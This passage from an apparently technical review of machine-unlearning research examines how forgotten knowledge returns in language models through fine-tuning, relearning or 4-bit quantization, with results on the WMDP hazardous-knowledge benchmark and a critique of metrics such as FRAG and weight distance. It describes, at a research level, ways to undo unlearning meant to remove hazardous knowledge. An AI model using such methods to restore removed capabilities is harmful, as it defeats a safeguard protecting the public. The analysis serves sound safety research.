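A retrained model's extraction strength rose by 0.008, and its utility was 0.596. FRP came closest to matching retraining in how little knowledge returned, but it lost about a sixth of the utility. On the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 42% correctly after FRP and fine-tuning on retain data, compared with 55% after RMU. FRP had also reduced the model's MMLU score from 79% to 67%.

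Across 30 models that had not collapsed, recovery had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with distance. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Selective pruning moved the weights further than FRP but resisted relearning less, which is a serious challenge to distance as a general predictor of recovery.

The averages also raise doubts about FRAG, because among the four methods that train the weights instead of pruning them, those with a higher FRAG recovered more, the opposite of the prediction. The same happened in the 3-billion-parameter model, apart from one tie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score mainly separates pruning from ordinary training and ranks the training methods only coarsely. The reported scores also exceed 1, the largest value the formula allows, so the paper probably uses a different scale.

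FRP controls which weights change, but most of the methods in the comparison also differ from it in other ways. An experiment could isolate the effect of weight selection by pruning equal numbers of weights by FRAG's criterion, by the reverse criterion and at random, then comparing the resulting models at matched levels of forgetting and utility.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Compression can bring back forgotten knowledge without any training. Developers often store each weight of a language model with only 4 bits, which allows 16 different values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the problem with the simplest scheme, in which these values are evenly spaced. If the weights range from −0.08 to 0.08, the spacing is 0.01. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.0234 to 0.0241. Both values round to 0.02, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

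Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, compared the size of unlearning updates with the gaps between neighbouring values in NF4, a common 4-bit format with uneven spacing. In the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest gap was about 0.00084, and the average weight update of existing methods was 47 to 828 times smaller. They conclude that rounding erases such updates.

Rounding makes a small update much noisier, which can disrupt it, but doesn't systematically cancel it. Suppose the rounded values are 0.01 apart and the weights lie at random positions between rounding boundaries. An update of 0.0007 then moves about 7% of the weights across a boundary. Each of these weights changes by the full 0.01, so the average change over many weights is still 0.0007.

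The measured effects are modest too. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Llama-3.1-8B, where MANSU is Sadhu and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Full precision | 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
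| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

The model unlearned with gradient ascent regained five points, but it had already lost its general ability. On the chemistry questions, its accuracy fell by about two points. The largest recovery in the study was 13 points, for SimNPO on cybersecurity questions with a Qwen model. Sadhu and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge, so the effect seems to vary greatly with the model and the task.

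MANSU restricts unlearning to a circuit, then enlarges any update smaller than the smallest gap in the 4-bit format, NF4, to the size of that gap. When Sadhu and colleagues omitted the enlargement, the drop in accuracy after rounding shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8, which suggests that larger updates survive better. However, accuracy also rose to 51.3% on the forget questions and fell to 47.1% on MMLU, so the two versions differed in more than their resistance to rounding. Enlargement also doesn't guarantee that every update survives, because NF4's gaps are wider away from zero, and rounding can still erase an update the size of the smallest gap there.

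Rounding also shows why distance is hard to interpret. If every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model had a rounding error typical of the smallest gap, the errors would add up to a displacement of about 22. That is much further than NPO moved the smaller Llama models, yet rounding usually leaves a model's abilities largely intact. The effect of a displacement also depends on its direction, so a short one can suppress a fact even though a much longer random one may do little.

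If rounding the weights acts like any other displacement, a flatter forget loss should help against it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports such a result for Llama-2-7B unlearning news articles. Its method produced a visibly smoother forget loss than standard unlearning, and the forgetting survived rounding to 4 bits. Forgetting was about 15% stronger and utility about 5% better than with SURE, an earlier method for the same problem. The evidence for the link to flatness is again a plot of the landscape.

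Siddiqui and colleagues found that rounding the weights of unlearned image classifiers did not restore the forgotten knowledge. Accuracy on the forgotten data stayed the same until the weights were rounded to about 8 bits, at which point the whole model collapsed. They suggest this is because unlearning changes each weight more in smaller networks. The same classifiers relearned the forgotten data easily, so resistance to rounding does not imply resistance to further training.

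### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether performance returns. Let $E_0$, $E_u$ and $E_r$ be a model's score originally, after unlearning and after relearning. Forgetting is reversible if

$$E_u\ll E_r\approx E_0,$$

and irreversible if

$$E_u\approx E_r\ll E_0.$$

Forgetting is called "catastrophic" when the model's general performance also collapses. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, because the loss is then confined to the forget set.

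The table shows results for Yi-6B, a language model, after 100 successive requests to remove abstracts and computer code. The original model correctly predicted 78.9% of the tokens in the forget set and 65.5% of those in the retain set.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
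| Gradient ascent, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| NPO, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

With gradient ascent, a learning rate six times as high made reversible forgetting irreversible. But performance on the retain set did not recover either, so this run ruined the model. No Yi-6B run with repeated unlearning requests produced irreversible forgetting confined to the forget set.

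Xu and colleagues compared hidden layers before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning to find out what distinguishes reversible from irreversible forgetting. PCA similarity measures whether the activations still vary along the same main direction, and PCA shift measures how far their average has moved. They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The structure of the activations mostly survived when forgetting was reversible, but the activations had drifted substantially when it was irreversible.

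One proposed explanation for the reversible cases is that small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving its features intact, as in the cat classifier. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across training settings. A high learning rate damages both the hidden layers and the ability to recover, so it could produce this correlation even if the measured features had no effect on recovery.

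Recovery in this framework is also not always evidence of suppression, because the definition allows relearning on the forget set itself. In several runs, forget accuracy ended above the original 78.9%, so the models had evidently learned something new. Only a retrained control could distinguish new learning from recovery.

The categories also depend on the metric. After six removal requests, a Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent at the higher learning rate scored 0% on two mathematics tests, and no more than 1.1% after relearning. Yet a membership inference attack worked almost as well as on the original model. The model was therefore irreversibly damaged when judged by its mathematics scores, but fully recovered when judged by the attack.

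### What the fine-tuning data contribute

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten knowledge even when the fine-tuning data does not contain it. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test images from the same classes, accuracy on the forget set recovered somewhat less than it did with the retain set. Since the images were of the same kind, recovery apparently depends partly on whether the model was originally trained on them. One possible reason is that the original weights fitted the retain images, so training on them again moves the model back towards those weights.

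Combining different kinds of data can also restore more knowledge than using one kind alone. In Chen and colleagues' tests of RMU on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, further training raised extraction strength by 0.31 with retain data, 0.32 with forget data and 0.64 with both. Their argument about activations may explain the strong effect of forget data, which activate the inputs that retain data leave inactive.

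The same argument suggests that sentence structure could matter as well as subject. The question "Which river crosses Brenholt?" contains no information about Tarnholt, but it probably activates many of the inputs that the model uses to answer "Which river crosses Tarnholt?" If unlearning has suppressed answers to questions of this form, training on another question with the same structure might lift the suppression for both. A text about Tarnholt's history might do less, even though its subject is closer. A fair test would vary structure and subject separately, keep the amount of text constant and apply the same fine-tuning to a retrained model.

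Results can also differ between data sets for reasons nobody has yet isolated. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image generators on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced fewer of the forgotten images than a retrained model given the same fine-tuning, but with photographs of celebrities, every one produced more.
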